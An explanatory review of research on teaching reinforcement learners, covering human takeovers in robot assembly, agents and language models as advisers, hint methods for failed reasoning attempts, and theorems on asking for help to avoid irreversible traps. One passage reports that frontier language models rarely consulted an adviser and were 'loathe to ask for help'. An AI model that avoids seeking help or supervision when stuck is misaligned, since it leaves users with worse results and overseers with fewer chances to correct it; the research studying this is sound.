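Some dangers are visible only to someone who knows the trade. *Harnessing human expertise for high-precision robotic assembly in industrialized construction* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes training a simulated robot to fit a window panel into a wall with 2 millimetres of clearance on each side. A slight tilt can wedge the panel, and pushing harder makes it worse. Experienced installers pull the panel back a little, turn it and try again. How far they pull and turn it depends on how it got stuck, and that relationship is hard to write down as a rule.

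The researchers call the teacher an installer, but they describe the one person who did the job only as a skilled operator. The operator recorded 50 demonstrations, then supervised the training with a 3D mouse. The instructions for taking over required the operator to recognise signs of trouble, such as uneven contact or stalled insertion, and to know how to free the panel, but not to step in for small imperfections. The operator also took over a few times purely to teach, setting up rare but mild misalignments and showing the robot how to recover.

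Each method had three hours of training. The table shows how many of 100 test attempts succeeded without help, and how many minutes the operator spent in control. The panel started in a rack in the easier version and at a random place on the ground in the harder one.

| Method | From the rack | From the ground |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 100%, 12 minutes | 100%, 15 minutes |
| Full method without takeovers | 87%, 0 minutes | 76%, 0 minutes |
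| HIL-SERL | 92%, 20 minutes | 82%, 26 minutes |
| One action at a time, with takeovers | 53%, 17 minutes | 56%, 35 minutes |
| One action at a time, without takeovers | 0%, 0 minutes | 0%, 0 minutes |

The full method chooses a second of movement at a time, as a sequence of ten actions, so it can learn to pull back and turn as a single manoeuvre. Choosing actions in sequences contributed more than the operator's help, but that help made a clear difference once the panel was in the opening. From the ground, the learner trained with takeovers finished every insertion it began, compared with 81% for the learner trained without them. The operator's time in control does not include the time spent watching, which took up most of the three hours.

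Jin and colleagues reported one training session per method, all with the same operator. They point out that repeating the sessions would mix the effects of chance with those of the operator's fatigue, timing and style. They did not measure how much operators differ, and they leave studies with several operators to future work. The whole experiment took place in a simulator, so nothing physical could break.

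The teachers in these four 2026 studies were experienced remote operators, expert drivers, a mix of ordinary drivers and safety testers, and one skilled operator. The studies report how well the machine performed after training and, in two cases, how much of the teacher's time the training took. None of them compares experts with novices on damage during learning.

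## Trained agents and language models as teachers

The teacher can be a program, such as a simple controller, an agent that has already learned the task, or a language model. A program can monitor every step of training without tiring, and a designer can copy it to supervise a thousand learners at once.

The main weakness of a trained program is that it gives an answer in every state, however little it has learned there. Suppose a teacher trained on the robot's floor is used on a new floor where the drop runs along the top. It has learned to send the robot up, away from the bottom row, so it may now send the robot over the edge, and its Q-values can still rate one action as clearly above the others as before. *Uncertainty-Aware LLM-Guided Policy Shaping for Sparse-Reward Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out a similar fault in language models, which can give wrong or invented answers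 with high confidence.

Designers therefore need a way to tell good teachers from bad ones. The survey *Agents Teaching Agents* (Da Silva, Warnell and colleagues, 2020) cites representative work on when to ask for advice and when to give it, but none on how to choose a teacher.

### The best player and the best teacher

Fachantidis and colleagues trained six Pac-Man agents to see which made the best teacher. Five used Q-learning with different discount factors. An agent with a factor of 0.05 gives little weight to anything beyond the next reward, while one with 0.999 gives substantial weight to rewards far in the future. The sixth used R-learning, which has no discount factor and values a move by adding up how much each reward that follows exceeds the agent's average reward per step. If the average is 2 points and a move leads to rewards of 5, 3 and then 2 points on every later step, its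 value is (5 − 2) + (3 − 2) = 4.

After 1,000 training games, each agent played 500 games alone. The coefficient of variation is the standard deviation of an agent's scores divided by their average.

| Agent | Average score | Coefficient of variation |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning, discount 0.9 | 3,634 | 0.33 |
| Q-learning, discount 0.05 | 2,754 | 0.44 |
| Q-learning, discount 0.2 | 2,668 | 0.47 |
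| Q-learning, discount 0.999 | 2,608 | 0.28 |
| Q-learning, discount 0.6 | 2,585 | 0.48 |
| R-learning | 2,493 | 0.28 |

Each agent then taught beginners by advising on every fourth step until it had given 1,000 pieces of advice. The most helpful teachers were the two with the lowest coefficient of variation. One of them was the R-learning agent, which had the lowest score but improved learners with every discount. Giving the teacher and learner the same discount did not always help. With both at 0.2, learners did significantly worse than they did without advice.

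An agent that scores well can teach badly because its Q-values assume that it will also choose all the later moves. Suppose a teacher that never slips advises the robot to move right from the fifth edge square. The teacher values this move at 5.9, since the station is six moves away. But the robot chooses the remaining five moves itself, with a 2.5% chance of driving over the edge on each. If it otherwise keeps moving right, the advice is worth about −3.6 to the robot. The value of advice to move up, away from the edge, depends less on what the robot does next. A teacher that takes over until the danger has passed avoids the problem by making the later moves itself.

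The evidence for the coefficient of variation is fairly weak. In a second experiment, Fachantidis and colleagues trained 30 Q-learning teachers with identical settings, which learned different policies by chance. A learner's score had a correlation of −0.3 with its teacher's coefficient of variation, which was statistically significant, and 0.3 with its teacher's average score, which narrowly missed significance. These correlations are equally strong, so they give little reason to prefer one statistic to the other, and both leave most of the difference between teachers unexplained. The experiment does show that the agent with the highest average score may not be the best teacher.

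### Learning when to advise

Fachantidis and colleagues also treated advising as a task that the teacher can learn by trial and error. The teacher has two actions, to advise or to stay silent. Its state includes the learner's state, the learner's progress and the remaining budget. The researchers compared silence to exploration and advising to exploitation, because a teacher that advises is using what it knows. The budget therefore limits how many times the teacher can exploit its knowledge.

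In their algorithm, Q-Teaching, silence earns nothing and advice earns

teacher's reward = teacher's value of the advised action − teacher's value of a baseline action

In one version, the baseline is the worst action available. On the seventh edge square from the earlier budget example, the teacher earns 7.3 − (−100) = 107.3 for advising "right", whatever the robot was going to do. In the other version, the baseline is the learner's own choice, so the teacher earns 107.3 if the robot was about to move down and nothing if it was about to move right. The second reward is more precise, but it is harder to learn from because it keeps changing as the learner improves. Fachantidis and colleagues blame this for the second version's weaker results with one of their two types of learner.

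The table shows learners' average scores over 1,000 training games. Q-Teaching here uses the worst action as its baseline. Zimmer's method, an earlier way of learning to teach, rewards the teacher according to the learner's rewards.

| Teacher | Sees the learner's intended action | Learner with 16 simple features | Learner with 7 designed features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zimmer's method | Yes | 2,145 | 3,218 |
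| Q-Teaching | Yes | 2,103 | 3,235 |
| Mistake correcting | Yes | 2,086 | 3,430 |
| Q-Teaching | No | 2,048 | 3,116 |
| Importance advising | No | 2,027 | 3,162 |
| Early advising | No | 1,910 | 3,113 |
| No advice | – | 1,485 | 3,080 |

With the better learners, the simple rule of correcting mistakes beat both methods of learning to teach, though the researchers had tuned the rule's threshold for each type of learner. Q-Teaching needs no threshold, but it first practised over 500 teaching sessions. Its sessions lasted between 18 and 42 games on average, compared with 1,000 for Zimmer's method, because they could end when the advice budget ran out. This much practice is practical in Pac-Man, but with physical robots near a drop, the practice itself would be dangerous, so the teacher would have to learn in a simulator.

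### Choosing among several teachers

A learner with several teachers can also choose among them while it trains. In *Conservative Bias in Multi-Teacher Learning*, Mesto and Cruz (2025) gave a Q-learner five teachers for a ten-by-ten grid. All five had trained to reach the same corner, but with different rewards. The learner consulted the teacher with the highest running total of past reward.

| Teacher | Reward at the goal | Reward per step | How often the learner chose it |
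|---|---|---|---|
| High reward | 100 | −0.1 | 1.49% |
| Low penalty | 10 | −0.01 | 5.35% for these three together |
| Balanced | 10 | −0.1 | |
| High penalty | 10 | −1 | |
| Conservative | 5 | −0.05 | 93.16% |

Mesto and Cruz explain that early in training, when the learner rarely reaches the goal, teachers with small step penalties lose the least. Fifty wasted steps subtract 5 points under the balanced teacher's rewards, 2.5 under the conservative teacher's, and only 0.5 under the low-penalty teacher's. The low-penalty teacher also offers more at the goal, so by this reasoning the learner should have preferred it. The five teachers also differed in where they started and how much they explored during training, and the experiment doesn't separate these effects.

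The selection rule probably matters too. Once a teacher's total reward is ahead, the learner keeps consulting that teacher and the total keeps growing, so an early lead can last for the whole run. With a rule based on average reward, the learner might favour a different teacher.

Mesto and Cruz suggest that this preference could act as a safeguard against risky strategies. Their grid can't show that because it has no dangerous squares, and its rewards cover only the goal, ordinary steps and running out of time. "Conservative" also describes the size of the teacher's rewards, not how carefully it moves. Its goal and step rewards are exactly half the balanced teacher's, and halving both doesn't change which route to the goal is best.

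A separate experiment measured how reliable advice has to be. The goal moved among the four corners and the centre every ten episodes, and the learner consulted the teacher trained for the goal's current position. The researchers varied *availability*, the chance of getting advice on a step, and *accuracy*, the chance that the advice was right. Wrong advice was always the action the teacher rated worst, and the learner always followed it. The shares of steps below come from multiplying the two settings.

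| Availability and accuracy | Steps with right advice | Steps with wrong advice | Average reward | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No teachers | 0% | 0% | −15.83 | 18.1% |
| 0.2 and 0.2 | 4% | 16% | −14.85 | 18.1% |
| 0.6 and 0.6 | 36% | 24% | 0.45 | 52.3% |
| 1.0 and 1.0 | 100% | 0% | 9.23 | 85.0% |

Mesto and Cruz report that advice stopped helping when either setting fell below 0.6. They tested values only in steps of 0.2, so the threshold could be anywhere between 0.4 and 0.6. The threshold also depends on their harsh definition of a mistake, since a teacher that made random errors would sometimes give good advice by luck. A learner that could refuse advice would also tolerate more errors. Even with supposedly perfect advice on every step, the learner missed the goal 15% of the time, which suggests that the teachers had not fully mastered the grid.

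### Turning text into actions

A language model's reply is text, so something has to turn it into an action. Kadkol and Wong (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from LLM-Generated (Suboptimal) Demonstrations*, do this by having Claude Sonnet 5.5 write a program before training starts. They give the model a description of a grid-world task and the manual for RLang, a small programming language for advice. The program it writes reads the seven-by-seven block of squares in the learner's view and picks an action by checking a list of rules in order of priority. For a task with a locked door, the program opens the door if it is directly ahead, picks up a key if one is directly ahead, heads for a visible key, and otherwise explores by following the wall. The language model doesn't have to run again during training, so giving advice takes almost no compute.

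Some of these programs failed by alternating between the same few actions or by walking in circles. Kadkol and Wong watched each program run and described its mistakes to the model in plain words. The easiest task needed no corrections and the longest needed about six rounds, so "effectively no human cost" is a slight exaggeration.

Other systems call the model during training and have to interpret each reply. In *Under the Influence* (2026), which studies language models that receive advice, one call extracts the recommended action from the adviser's text. A second call evaluates the state that action would lead to. A third call chooses an action without seeing the advice, so persuasive wording can't influence the choice. With each action, the system updates its estimate of how useful the adviser is.

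The advice can also shift the probabilities of the learner's actions without dictating one. *MIRA* (2026) consults a language model online only when the learner's stored plans have given it almost no useful guidance for several episodes in a row. It then lowers the scores of actions that the model discourages. If the robot gives all four moves a score of 0, each has a 25% chance. Subtracting 2 from the score for "down" reduces its chance to about 4%. Because the penalty is limited, the learner can overrule the advice later if its own values strongly favor a discouraged action, but the robot can also still drive off the edge. *MIRA* screens the model's suggestions first, which removes some invented ones but not every confident error.

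### What the learner gains and what it copies

Advice from language models often helps most at the start of training and hinders the agent later. In *Large Language Model Integration with Reinforcement Learning to Augment Decision-Making* (2025), a language model taught an agent for cyber operations, and the designers reduced its guidance by 25% per training interval until it reached zero. The agent learned faster at first. But after 80 episodes of learning only from the teacher, it put nearly all its probability on a single action, and this overconfidence disrupted its attempts to surpass the teacher. The researchers suggest asking the language model for a probability for each action, so that the agent still considers alternatives.

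Kadkol and Wong tested more precisely how copying harms the learner. In their main task, the learner has to find a key, unlock a door, put the key down and collect a box in the next room. They began with a program that did all eight parts of the task correctly, then replaced one or two parts with random actions. During training, the learner sometimes followed the program to explore. At first it acted randomly on 25% of steps, took the advised action on another 25% and made its own choice on the rest. The shares of random and advised actions gradually fell to 2.5% each.

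They compared two ways of setting the learner's initial Q-values. The first trained the Q-values on the program's successful actions. The second trained another network to imitate the program, recorded the rewards that followed each state, and used these to give every action in a state the same starting value. If a state was worth 0.6, for example, all its actions started at 0.6. These values distinguished promising states from others but did not favor any action within a state.

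A learner without advice earned almost nothing. Learners that began by copying the program's actions did well at first, then collapsed to near zero between 500,000 and a million steps, because new experience overwrote the copied behaviour before they had learned a replacement. When one part of the program was damaged, these learners recovered to a return of only about 0.4 to 0.7 by two million steps. Learners that began with state values didn't collapse, and most reached about 0.9 within 500,000 steps.

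The amount of harm depended on which part was missing. A program that acted randomly near the key still picked it up eventually, so it scored about 0.88 by itself. A program that searched for the box at random scored about 0.2. The learner it taught took most of the training run to catch up with the other learners, but ended far above its teacher.

Nothing in these tasks could damage the learner. The better method would be a poor starting point for the robot, because on an edge square worth 5.9 it would start every move at 5.9, including "down". The robot would still have to fall to learn that "down" is worse.

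### Models that don't ask

A language model can be the learner as well as the teacher. Asawa, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *How to Train Your Advisor*, train a small model to advise a larger one, which stays fixed. The adviser learns from whether the larger model's final answer is right. On a test of tax calculations, GPT-4.1 mini got 64.8% right alone, 52.0% with an untrained adviser and 76.8% with the trained one. The same trained adviser raised GPT-5.2's score from 67.2% to 85.6%, although it had never been used with that model before. On standard mathematics problems, where the larger model already had more knowledge than the adviser could acquire, advice brought no significant gain.

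The researchers also considered letting the larger model decide when to call the adviser, so that it would ask only when stuck. They found that frontier models, the most capable available at the time, rarely called the adviser and were "loathe to ask for help" unless training could push them to do so. This is a passing remark about models from 2025, with no figures, so it doesn't show how common the problem is now.

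Kim, Li and Lee (2026), in *Learning to Ask*, found that smaller models without special training didn't consistently ask for advice more often on harder problems, and some asked less. When the models did call the adviser, doing so often lowered their accuracy on those problems. One reason may be that the adviser sees only the question, not the reasoning behind it, and many questions left out information it needed.

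Their remedy trains the model to ask in three stages:

1. The model attempts each training problem 16 times alone. If it solves the problem 12 times or fewer, the right decision is to ask. The model earns a reward of 1 for matching that decision and 0 otherwise.
2. A second small model learns to write the questions. It earns a reward only if the question is complete, the reply fits a length limit and the first model then answers correctly.
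3. The first model trains with the whole system, and correct answers now count too. Before it asks, they count for less than making the right decision about asking.

The last rule prevents the model from asking all the time. Suppose a correct answer adds 0.1 at that point. On a problem the model usually solves, a correct answer earns 0.1 if the model asks for help and 1.1 if it doesn't. Even a wrong answer without help earns 1. After the model has asked, only the final answer counts.

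At the same cost, the trained system outperformed methods that hand whole problems or individual steps to the larger model. It also worked with advisers from other model families without further training. But the first stage requires problems with checkable answers and 16 attempts at each, which is practical for mathematics and code but not for a robot that a single fall would break.

If a model doesn't ask for help, a supervisor can step in, but timing is difficult with language models too. In *From Uncertainty to Action*, Li, Duan and colleagues (2026) tried four kinds of correction at every step before the last in 1,864 task attempts by language-model agents, then ran each altered attempt to the end, which produced about 82,000 outcomes. The agents' uncertainty could be used to identify attempts that were going to fail, but no single signal reliably showed at which step a correction would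 help. A trained rule that limited how many successful attempts it disturbed raised success by 7.8 points on average.

### Hints when every attempt fails

Reasoning models often train by comparing several attempts at the same problem, and this stops working when all of them fail. In a widely used method called GRPO, each attempt earns 1 if its answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The method subtracts the group's average and divides by the standard deviation:

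advantage = (reward − average reward) / standard deviation

Training makes attempts with positive advantages more likely and those with negative advantages less likely. If all eight attempts fail, every reward equals the average, so the model learns nothing from the problem.

*Learning to Hint for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a second model to write hints for these problems. The hinter receives the question, one of the failed attempts and a reference solution, and writes several hints. The learner then tries again with each hint. If three of eight attempts with one hint succeed, the average reward is 0.375 and the standard deviation is about 0.48, so each success has an advantage of about 1.29 and each failure about −0.77. These eight attempts replace the failed group in training.

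A hint that leads to eight successes is useless, because every reward again equals the average. A hint that gives away the answer might produce both successes and failures without teaching the learner to solve the problem alone. The method therefore scores hints on whether they lead to differing rewards and on how well the lesson should transfer to the original question. The hinter also trains on these scores, so it learns to teach this particular learner.

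When the learner fails a problem completely, *Rationale-Guided Policy Optimization* (2026) shows it the first part of the reference solution on the next pass through the problems. If a twelve-line solution is divided into four parts, the learner sees three lines. An answer written with these lines counts only if it scores higher than every unaided attempt at the same problem, because the lines don't always help.

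In *When All Rollouts Fail* (2026), teacher and learner write the solution together. At each word or word fragment, the system keeps only options that both models rank highly, then chooses among them in proportion to the learner's probabilities. Suppose the learner gives "multiply" a probability of 0.5, "add" 0.3 and "divide" 0.1, while the teacher ranks "divide" first and "add" second. If the learner's probabilities for the kept options must total at least 0.2, "divide" alone is not enough, so the system also keeps "add". It then writes "add" with probability 0.3 / 0.4 = 75% and "divide" with 25%. This rules out the mistaken "multiply" while keeping the solution close to what the learner might have written.

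In all three methods, help comes after a failure, as it does in the budgeted teaching of web agents. A failed attempt at a mathematics problem uses only computation, so waiting does no harm, but a physical robot has to get help during the attempt.

### A learned supervisor for a robot

*UniIntervene++* trains a supervisor, called the scheduler, to provide that help. The scheduler gives control of a robot arm to the learner, to a program that steers back to a demonstrated path, or to a script that plans the task. It is also a Q-learner. Its inputs are camera images processed by a frozen copy of part of the learner's network and a record of the results of its recent choices, such as how far the arm moved and what forces it met.

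The scheduler discounts rewards by the number of steps taken, since each choice lasts a different number of steps. Suppose the script always succeeds in 40 steps and the learner succeeds half the time in 20, for a reward of 1 at the end. At a discount of 0.99, the script is worth 0.68 before penalties. A penalty of 0.05 for calling it and 0.001 per step lowers this to 0.59. The learner has only the per-step penalty and is worth 0.39, so the scheduler chooses the script. When the learner succeeds 90% of the time, it is worth 0.72 and the scheduler chooses the learner.

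The learner stores help from these programs in both sets of experience, as HIL-SERL does with human corrections, so the programs teach the learner as well as rescue it. Without the path-correction program, the final success rate fell from 88% to 50% on moving a ring and from 85% to 47% on folding a towel.

A person still supplies the demonstrations and can override everything, and the scheduler can't choose or refuse that override. People controlled the arm for at most 2.58% of steps in any of the five tasks, and for none in towel folding. An earlier version, UniIntervene, used a fixed method for deciding when to intervene, which it had learned before training began. It needed people for 18.84% of steps on average. It succeeded in 83.67% of attempts, compared with 89.67% for the new system, though it did slightly better at wiping a whiteboard.

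These figures include only the steps a person controlled, not the time spent watching. Someone still had to be ready to take over, especially early in training. Training took between 29 and 131 minutes per task. The researchers don't report how many dangerous moments occurred, or how many the scheduler would have missed without a person there.

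## What can be proved when the agent may ask

Several theorems now exist for learners that can ask for help. A theorem holds in every environment that meets its assumptions, not just in the one simulator or laboratory where researchers counted accidents. This includes environments where the first accident would end an experiment. How useful each theorem is depends on its assumptions.

### Heaven or Hell

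Suppose a learner must choose between two doors that look the same from outside and lock once it has gone through. Behind one door it will earn a reward of 1 on every step forever, and behind the other it will earn 0. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) call this the "Heaven or Hell" problem in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*.

A learner with no other information can only guess. If it picks the left door with probability p, it ends up in Hell with probability 1 − p when Heaven is on the left, and with probability p when Heaven is on the right. At least one of these probabilities is 50% or more. So for every learner, there is an arrangement of the doors in which its expected loss is at least half of the available reward. Extra computing power or time doesn't help, because the learner has nothing left to decide after the first step.

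*Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) describes a version in which the learner faces the choice on every step. The good action earns a reward of 1 and leaves the learner where it is, while the bad one sends it to a *trap*, a state from which it can never make up the loss. For the robot on the forty-square floor, the bottom of the drop is a trap.

Most reinforcement learning theory avoids the problem of traps by assumption. Some theorems apply only if the learner can get from any state to any other, and some assume that it returns to the start after each episode. Others compare the learner with the best it could still do from its present state. A learner already in Hell meets that standard whatever it does, since every action there is equally good. Kosoy points out that algorithms designed to do well by such a standard in a broad enough range of environments eventually enter every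 trap they encounter, because they keep exploring at random.

*When to Ask for Help* (2022) drops the assumption that the learner can always return to an earlier state, but lets it ask a person to reset the environment. A reset helps when a robot arm has pushed an object out of reach, but not when the robot has broken. To avoid that kind of damage, the learner has to get its information before it acts.

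### Regret against the teacher

Theorists measure a learner by its *regret*, which is usually the gap between the reward it earns and the reward of the best possible policy. Plaut and colleagues use the teacher as the standard instead:

regret = teacher's expected total reward over T steps − learner's expected total reward over T steps

The teacher and learner start in the same state, and from then on each one's state depends on its own actions. If the teacher would have gone to Heaven and the learner goes to Hell, the learner's regret is T − 1, because it misses the reward for every step after the first.

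The theorems require both regret and the number of questions to grow more slowly than T, the number of steps. Both limits are needed because a learner could avoid all regret by asking on every step, or avoid burdening its teacher by never asking. If both quantities grew like the square root of T, for example, a run of 10,000 steps would have a regret of 100 and 100 questions, so the learner would ask on 1% of steps. In a run of a million steps, both would be 1,000, and the learner would ask on 0.1% of steps. A learner that asked on 1% of its steps forever would not meet this requirement, though many engineers would be happy with it.

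These limits are growth rates, and they leave out constant factors that can be very large.

### A teacher who never enters a trap

Kosoy proved a limit of this kind for Clouse's setting, in which the learner can let a teacher act in its place. The learner starts with a finite list of hypotheses, one of which is true. Each hypothesis describes how the environment responds to actions and how the teacher behaves in it.

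The teacher must be *ε-sane*, which means that it never takes an action that destroys long-term value, and that in every state it has a probability above ε of taking an action that is optimal in the long term. It can otherwise be mediocre.

The learner then proceeds as follows:

1. At the start of each interval, it picks a hypothesis at random, in proportion to how strongly it believes each one, and adopts the best policy for that hypothesis.
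2. Before each action, it goes through all the hypotheses still on its list. If the teacher would never take this action under one of them, the learner delegates the move to the teacher.
3. If the teacher might take the action under every remaining hypothesis, the action is safe, because a sane teacher takes only safe actions. The learner then acts alone.
4. It updates its beliefs with everything it sees, including what the teacher did, and strikes off hypotheses that have become too improbable.

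Suppose that, for the choice that comes up on every step, the learner gives 50% probability to each of two hypotheses: "left" is the good action, or "right" is. It happens to pick the first and plans to go left. Under the second hypothesis, left leads to the trap and the teacher would never choose it, so the learner delegates. The teacher goes left, which the second hypothesis ruled out. After this single question, the learner discards that hypothesis and goes left by itself from then on.

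The general theorem uses a discount γ, and 1/(1 − γ) replaces the number of steps as the horizon. At a discount of 0.9999, the horizon is 10,000. Regret grows like the horizon to the power 3/4, which is 1,000 here, and the number of questions grows like the horizon's fourth root, which is 10.

Ten questions in ten thousand steps would be remarkably few, but the constant factors in both limits are large. Both limits also grow with the number of hypotheses to the power 1.5, so ten times as many hypotheses raise them more than 30-fold. With 100 hypotheses, even if every other factor were 1, the limit on regret would fall below the total available reward only for horizons of more than a trillion steps. A hundred hypotheses is also very few for a physical environment, and the true one has to be among them.

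Kosoy measures regret against the best possible policy, so the learner ends up better than a mediocre teacher. A learner that always delegated would not. Suppose a robot chooses among ten safe machines that pay different amounts. A teacher who picks at random is ε-sane for any ε below 0.1, and a learner that always delegated to this teacher would earn the average payment forever.

A less skilled teacher makes learning slower. With four actions, cutting ε from 5% to 1% raises the limit on regret by about 44% and triples the limit on questions. But the teacher must never take an unsafe action. A teacher who steps off the edge even once in a million moves is not ε-sane for any ε, so the theorem's guarantee does not apply. Worse, the learner may treat "down" as a safe action because one of its hypotheses allows the teacher to take it.

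### Assuming the worst

In *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, Cohen and Hutter (2020) replace the finite list of world-models with an infinite one, which can include roughly everything a computer program could simulate. Their learner can cope with environments that change over time and situations that never repeat exactly.

The learner is *pessimistic*. It selects models from most to least probable until their combined probability exceeds a threshold β. It then scores each policy by the lowest value that any of the selected models gives it, and follows the policy with the highest score.

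Suppose the robot assigns four models probabilities of 60%, 30%, 8% and 2%. In the first two, the bottom row is solid and moving right along it is worth 0.9. In the third, the row is crumbling, so moving right is worth 0. Moving up is worth at least 0.4 in all four. With β at 0.8, the robot keeps only the first two models and moves right. With β at 0.95, it also keeps the third, so the lowest value of moving right falls to 0 and the robot moves up.

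A learner like this would never try anything new, so it needs a teacher to show it what else is possible. At each step it samples one world-model and one model of the teacher from its beliefs, and calculates how much reward the teacher would get in that world. It defers to the teacher if that reward exceeds the learner's own pessimistic value by more than a random margin. For example, if the teacher would get 0.8, the pessimistic value is 0.4 and the margin is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 2, the learner defers 20% of the time. It also defers whenever its own best policy has a pessimistic value of zero.

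Cohen and Hutter prove that the probability of deferring falls to zero over time, while the value of the learner's policy rises to at least that of the teacher's. They also prove a safety result, which they call Probably Respecting Precedent. For an event E that has never happened,

probability that the learner never causes E for the first time ≥ 1 − (1 − β) / w

Here w is the learner's initial belief in a model in which the world behaves exactly as it really does until E happens, after which every reward is zero.

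In the proof, this model makes the same predictions as the true model until E occurs, so no earlier observation can count against it. If β is high enough, the model therefore stays among those the learner considers. Any policy that leads straight to E then has a pessimistic value of zero, so the learner either does something else or hands the decision to the teacher.

If w is 0.001 and β is 0.99999, the learner avoids causing E with probability at least 99%. If β is only 0.99, the formula gives −9, which guarantees nothing. Letting the teacher act for a while at the beginning can help because it strengthens the learner's belief in the true world.

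E only has to be an event that some program, within set limits on time and memory, could check for. Nobody has to describe it in advance or even be able to recognize it at once. This is an advantage over having a person watch the agent and step in because, as Cohen and Hutter observe, a person may fail to recognize a sequence of actions that leads to disaster, even one they would never carry out themselves.

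However, the guarantee covers only first occurrences. Once the teacher has driven the robot off the edge, the theorem no longer rules out the learner doing the same. A pessimistic learner also doesn't simply copy its teacher. If the teacher chooses between two actions by tossing a fair coin, and one action yields twice the reward of the other, the learner comes to favour the action with the higher reward, however high β is.

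The performance result compares the learner with the teacher only from the learner's current state, so even a learner already in Hell would satisfy it. It also holds only in the limit and does not establish how many steps or questions that takes. Nobody can carry out the calculation except for very simple sets of models. Cohen and Hutter present the learner as an idealization that practical methods might approximate.

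### Asking someone to try it

In *Active Roll-outs in MDP with Irreversible Dynamics*, Maillard and colleagues (2019) also let the learner specify a policy and request a *roll-out*, a record of what happens when somebody carries it out. For a large class of problems with traps, the regret over T steps grows like the square root of T, and the total length of the roll-outs grows only like the logarithm of T. For 10,000 steps, before constant factors, the regret is about 100 and the total roll-out length is about 9.

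These rates are much better than the others in this section, but they depend on a number that describes how bad an irreversible action can be in the given environment. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) states that both regret and roll-outs grow in proportion to T in the worst case. The result also covers only a finite number of states, and it requires a way to try out a dangerous policy without destroying the robot, which probably means a very accurate simulator.

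### Avoiding catastrophe and nothing else

A physical learner almost never meets the same state twice, so it has to apply advice given in one state to others. Plaut and colleagues first studied this in a simpler problem, in which the learner only has to avoid catastrophe and gets no reward for doing the task well.

At each step, the agent's action has some probability of avoiding catastrophe, and the chance of surviving the whole run is the product of these probabilities. If every step is 99.9% safe, the chance of surviving 1,000 steps is about 37%. At 99.999%, it is about 99%. The learner never sees these probabilities, since in real life one sees only whether a disaster happened. It learns only what the teacher would do, and only when it asks.

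Regret here is the teacher's chance of survival minus the learner's. Total regret has to go to zero as the planned length of the run increases. It isn't enough for the average regret per step to shrink, because a tiny risk on each of many steps can still add up to near-certain disaster. The result is that a designer who plans for a longer run can choose settings that make the total smaller, even though the risk a learner has already taken can't decrease.

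The learner can carry advice over because of an assumption called *local generalisation*. Suppose the learner is in state s and remembers what the teacher advised in a similar state s′. Then

difference in the chance of avoiding catastrophe in s, between the teacher's action for s and its action for s′ ≤ L × distance between s and s′

L is a constant that limits how fast the risk of catastrophe from following earlier advice grows with distance from where the advice was given. If L is 0.1 per metre, advice from 20 centimetres away adds at most 2 percentage points to that risk.

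This is not enough. Plaut and colleagues prove that for any learner whose number of questions grows more slowly than T, there are environments in which the teacher is perfectly safe and the learner is almost certain to cause a catastrophe. To prove this, they divide a line into many short sections. In each section, one of two actions is always safe, and the other is slightly dangerous, most of all in the middle of the section. The safe action varies from section to section with no pattern, so an answer in one section is useless in the next.

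Suppose a line of length 1 is divided into 10,000 sections, L is 1, and the learner takes a million steps and asks 1,000 questions. At least 9,000 sections never get an answer, so the learner has to guess there and is wrong half the time. A wrong guess carries an average risk of 1 in 40,000, but the learner makes about 450,000 of them, so its chance of surviving is about 1 in 77,000.

The learner therefore also needs the teacher's behaviour to follow a pattern it can learn from examples. Plaut and colleagues assume that the teacher's policy belongs to a known class and limit how flexible that class is, using either of two standard measures.

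The *VC dimension* is the largest number of states for which the class contains a policy for every possible combination of answers. Suppose the class contains, for each distance x, the policy "brake when the obstacle is closer than x metres". At any single distance, some of these policies brake and others don't, but none brakes at 20 metres and keeps going at 10, so the VC dimension is 1. The *Littlestone dimension* is the number of mistakes that an opponent can force by choosing each new state after seeing the learner's previous answers. For the braking policies it is infinite, because the opponent can always pick a new distance between the longest one known to require braking and the shortest one known not to.

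When only the VC dimension is finite, the states must also be *smooth*, meaning they don't concentrate too much in small regions. With a smoothness σ of 0.1, the next state has at most a 10% chance of falling in a region that covers 1% of the floor.

Under these conditions, a fairly simple learner succeeds by following a standard learning algorithm most of the time and asking when the state is unfamiliar. Over 10,000 steps in an environment where a single number describes the state, its extra risk is bounded by about 0.05 and its questions by about 2,150, ignoring constants and logarithms. Plaut and colleagues conclude that a class of policies that is learnable without catastrophic risk is also learnable with it if the learner can ask. They leave open whether a learner could earn high reward at the same time.

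### High reward without resets

The 2025 paper answers yes. The learner gets one continuous run with no resets, there may be infinitely many states, and some of them may be impossible to leave. On each step:

1. A standard learning algorithm proposes an action.
2. The learner looks up the states in which it has asked because of unfamiliarity. Among those where the teacher chose this same action, it finds the nearest.
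3. If the nearest one is farther away than a threshold, the learner asks, does what the teacher says, and stores the state with the answer.
4. Otherwise it carries out the proposed action.
5. On a random share of all steps, it also uses the teacher's answer to train the standard algorithm.

PI-SRL has a similar distance threshold, but it measures the distance to the nearest stored state, whatever action is stored with it. The difference matters for the robot that wrongly believes "down" is good on the bottom row. It may have many familiar squares close by where the teacher said to move right, but the nearest square where the teacher said "down" is at least one row up. If the threshold for the distance to that square is less than a row, the robot asks before it moves. With a larger threshold, it can drive off the edge.

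The standard algorithm can be a weighted vote among candidate policies. Whenever the learner uses one of the teacher's answers for training, it cuts the weight of each policy that disagreed with the teacher to about 37% of its previous value, then rescales all the weights to add up to 1.

Plaut and colleagues prove their result through three *reductions*, each of which turns a solution to an easier problem into one for a harder problem. In an example run of 10,000 steps on a track of length 1, with L at 1, the threshold is 0.01 and the learner asks its training questions on 1,000 steps. If the teacher also follows one of two known policies, a learner that heard the right answer after every step would make at most one mistake.

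- **From constant answers to occasional ones.** The algorithm trains only on the steps with a training question, one in ten. One mistake in that sample corresponds to about 10 in the whole run.
- **From mistakes to catastrophes.** The learner acts alone only within 0.01 of a state where the teacher gave the same advice. By local generalisation, each of the 10 mistakes therefore adds at most 0.01 to the risk, for a total of 0.1.
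- **From catastrophes to lost reward.** Here the algorithm doesn't change at all. A wrong turn can cost at most the reward of the whole run, about 10,000, so an added risk of 0.1 corresponds to a regret of about 1,000.

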